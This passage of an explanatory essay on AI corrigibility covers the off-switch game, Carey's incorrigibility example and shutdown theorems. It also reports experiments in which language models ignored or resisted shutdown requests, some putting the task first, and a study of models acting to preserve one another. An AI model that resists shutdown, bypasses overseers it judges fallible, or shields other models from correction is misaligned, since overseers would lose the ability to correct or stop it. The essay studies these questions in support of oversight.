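
0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so it expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

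Deferring is best because the robot learns something from her decision, which it wouldn't from a switch that went off at random. If a fault stopped the robot half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth −0.1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

If the person judges wrongly at a rate e, she will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

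0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e × (−2) = 0.6 − 1.4e

If she errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.46, so the robot still defers. Above about 43 per cent, it switches itself off instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of their model, she would wrongly stop the good action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time, so deferring would be worth about 0.34.

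A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to her, because acting is worth 1 and deferring to a perfect judge is also worth 1. If she errs at any rate e above zero, deferring is worth only 1 − e, and the robot does better to bypass her. This can also happen when the robot is slightly uncertain. If it is 99 per cent sure, acting is worth 0.97 and deferring is worth 0.99 − 1.01e, so it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

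Sometimes the robot would be right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine that is wrongly certain about what people want would ignore an adult for the same reason. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, since a machine with no idea what people want can't do much for them. The more options the machine has, the more usefulness designers have to give up to make it defer.

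*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the robot each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less. For example, a robot that sees a fact the person can't may know that she is about to stop a good action by mistake.

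The original game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it could find out some other way, it could get the full 0.6 without deferring to her. A superintelligence might learn a great deal about people from their books and messages and conclude that it no longer needs to ask them. People would lose nothing if it had learned correctly, but they want an off switch in case it hasn't.

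### Machines that misunderstand people

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that whether people can correct such a machine depends heavily on the machine having the right uncertainty about the reward.

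In one of Carey's examples, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the machine evaluates the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain and treats her orders as evidence, but the risky action looks better than the safe one under both possibilities, so it will take the risky action even if she orders it to shut down.

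With this machine, she loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. In the other 95 per cent she gains at most 2, which adds at most 1.9 to the average. She therefore loses on average whatever orders she gives, and an off switch doesn't help if the machine obeys it only when it has a reason to.

She can do better if programmers build the machine so that it always obeys a shutdown order, whatever it believes. She can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. In 90 per cent of cases this earns her 1, and in the rest it earns her 0. This fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order takes effect. Carey also considers the matched reward from the table above, which works if avoiding the order leaves the machine worse off, but not if avoidance happens to bring even a trivial benefit.

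A defender of the off-switch game could answer that a well-designed machine would allow for errors in its own design. Carey doubts this is practical, because the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer can reason about so many possibilities. He would rather rely on one small module that people can verify than on the correctness of everything the machine believes.

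A system can resist correction even when its code contains no errors. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The system is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off, because it is unsure only how to produce satisfaction, not whether satisfaction is the right goal.

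A machine with the right starting assumptions may still be unable to learn enough about a person's goals by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single observed action can leave the observer well short of certainty if it would serve more than one goal. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or a snack. He would go to the kitchen for tea, but for a snack he is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the corner shop. When the robot sees him go to the kitchen, the probability that he wants tea rises only to two thirds, however rational he is. The paper proposes that people choose actions partly to show what they want, and that machines interpret those actions accordingly.

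### Ways around the shutdown theorem

Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem has little bearing on a machine that people have asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it finds in the street but drops it when told to. Thorstad argues that a machine could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks it to.

The request might change what the machine believes. In the example from the off-switch game, a robot that was 99 per cent sure of its action would expect a payoff of 0.97 from acting. If an urgent order to stop reduced its confidence to 60 per cent, it would expect a payoff of −0.2 and prefer to shut down. The machine might also care about respecting people's wishes, and so object to disobeying an order even if the results were the same. This would contradict Thornley's assumption that the machine cares only about results.

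Both replies describe a machine that already cares about what people want, but corrigibility was attractive because overseers wouldn't need to know whether it does. Thorstad answers that a machine could fall well short of sharing human values and still care enough to stop when people warn it of a catastrophe. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule this out, but overseers would need evidence that their own machine cared that much.

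Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár proved another theorem, about goals that a system learns in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Suppose one such goal favours shutting down in a new situation, but the system could also reach a state that it can keep returning to. Swapping the values that the goal gives to that state and to being off produces another goal that fits the training just as well. This second goal favours staying on, provided the system cares enough about the distant future. If the system could reach nine such states, at most about one goal in ten would favour shutdown.

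Thorstad objects that training also shapes what a system does in new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that the equal probabilities are implausible. But the game-playing agent that ran past the coin was also applying what it had learned in training to new levels, and it had learned the wrong thing. So shutdown may be much more likely than the theorem implies, but how likely depends on what the system has learned.

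Thornley's way around his theorem is to build a system that has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, because it compares two courses of events only if they last equally long. Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. A system that is indifferent between 10 points today and 10 tomorrow will prefer 11 tomorrow, so even a small bonus can make it prefer to stay on, whereas Thornley's system would still have no preference.

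Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained small agents to behave like this in simple grid worlds, where an agent could collect coins and extend its run by pressing a button. Thorstad reports that they measured the agents' neutrality by the formula

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chose each half the time would score 1, and one that chose the longer run 90 per cent of the time would score about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length of run they chose.

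Thorstad objects that such agents are wasteful. If the short run offers one coin and the long run offers 100, an ordinary agent will choose the long run and collect 100. A neutral agent will choose at random and average 50.5, and the gap grows as the long run offers more coins. A robot with no preference about how long it runs might not recharge its battery. Safety requires some of this loss, because an agent that would make some effort to run longer would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

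*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. It treats shutdown as part of every action the machine might take, and requires that blocking a shutdown order always be worse for the machine than some alternative. Non-Archimedean utilities are values that no amount of something else can outweigh. A machine that valued obedience this way wouldn't block a shutdown order, no matter how many vaccinations that would make possible.

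These proposals describe the preferences a corrigible system would have. Developers would still need a way to give those preferences to a large trained network, and a way to check that they had succeeded.

### Correction as repeated prediction

Hellrigel-Holderbaum objects that people would still have to predict a corrigible system's goals. Corrigibility gives them several attempts, but after each correction they have to choose a new goal and predict whether the system will adopt it. He makes a similar objection to machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it over time, because someone has to predict that the machines will reach the right conclusion.

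Being able to try again is still a large advantage. Suppose each attempt gives a system the right goal half the time, and overseers notice nine out of ten wrong goals before they do irreversible harm. If the system always accepts correction, the overseers will end up with the right goal about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent with a single attempt. If they noticed only half of the wrong goals, they would succeed about 67 per cent of the time. So corrigibility can make up for poor predictions, provided that people recognise failures in time and the system accepts correction every time.

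### Whether language models stop when asked

In the best-known experiment on this, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems in 2025. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

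The researchers had not told those models to let themselves be shut down. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if it couldn't finish the problems, its resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

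Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test and found that the wording mattered even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84 per cent of runs when the instructions told it only that it might have to shut down and should allow this. When they also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out, it complied in all 1,000 runs. Clear instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, even when the models had information that a newer system would replace them.

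The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had been trying to finish the task, and that this test provided little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's researchers largely agree. But the argument from convergent subgoals never depended on such a drive, so its absence would be little reassurance. The DeepMind result is encouraging because it shows that, at least in this setting, these models prioritized a clear instruction over their task, though whoever writes the instructions still has to foresee the conflict.

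*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested seven newer models this October. The researchers took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. They used 150 tasks or conversations, six versions of the request and ten cut-off points, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the operator.

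With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on conversations with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the check. In a third test they hid false requests to stop in files the models read, where the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

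| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check (%) | Failed to stop, without one (%) | Stopped for a false request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. It therefore seems to have ignored them mostly because it couldn't verify who was asking, and the same caution protected it from the false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. Owners can easily correct a system that obeys every order to stop, but other people can also use those orders to sabotage it.

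Doubt doesn't explain every failure, because 61 per cent of failures in the developers' conversations came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 was warned that it had almost used up its budget and should stop, but it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to the request, and on the programming tasks they didn't run the commands it gave, so their rates don't measure determined resistance. In the developers' conversations, nearly a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, and these models may have misunderstood the options. The rates also can't be compared with Palisade's, because Palisade counted only models that managed to keep working.

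Models may also interfere with attempts to correct other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another, and did so more when they had information that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a problem for overseers who use one AI to decide when to switch off another.

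### What overseers would still have to know

Corrigibility reduces how much overseers have to know about a system's goals, but it doesn't remove the need to know them, because the system's willingness to accept correction either is one of its goals or depends on them. If overseers were right about that willingness, they could be wrong about most of the system's goals and correct them later. Developers can also train and test for this willingness directly, as the signature check shows.

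Corrigibility is easier to state than the whole of human values, but parts of it are still vague. Nobody has a precise definition of manipulation, and it is hard to define because even an honest explanation of a plan changes what listeners want to do. Overseers also need to know when to shut a system down, which was Wiener's worry, and a system that merely stops when told won't help them decide. The requirement that the system not deceive its overseers is therefore as important as the requirement that it allow shutdown, but the shutdown experiments don't test for deception.

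Overseers most need to know whether the system would accept correction once it could refuse. Like Arvan's language model, a system acting to preserve its present goal might behave well only until people could no longer correct it, and overseers couldn't tell this from its record up to then.

Carey's small verified module would be enough for a system that can't get around its off switch, whatever the system wanted. A superintelligence might find a way around any module, and people would then depend entirely on its willingness to stop. They would need evidence of that willingness from its design, its training or its internal workings, and no current method can provide that evidence.
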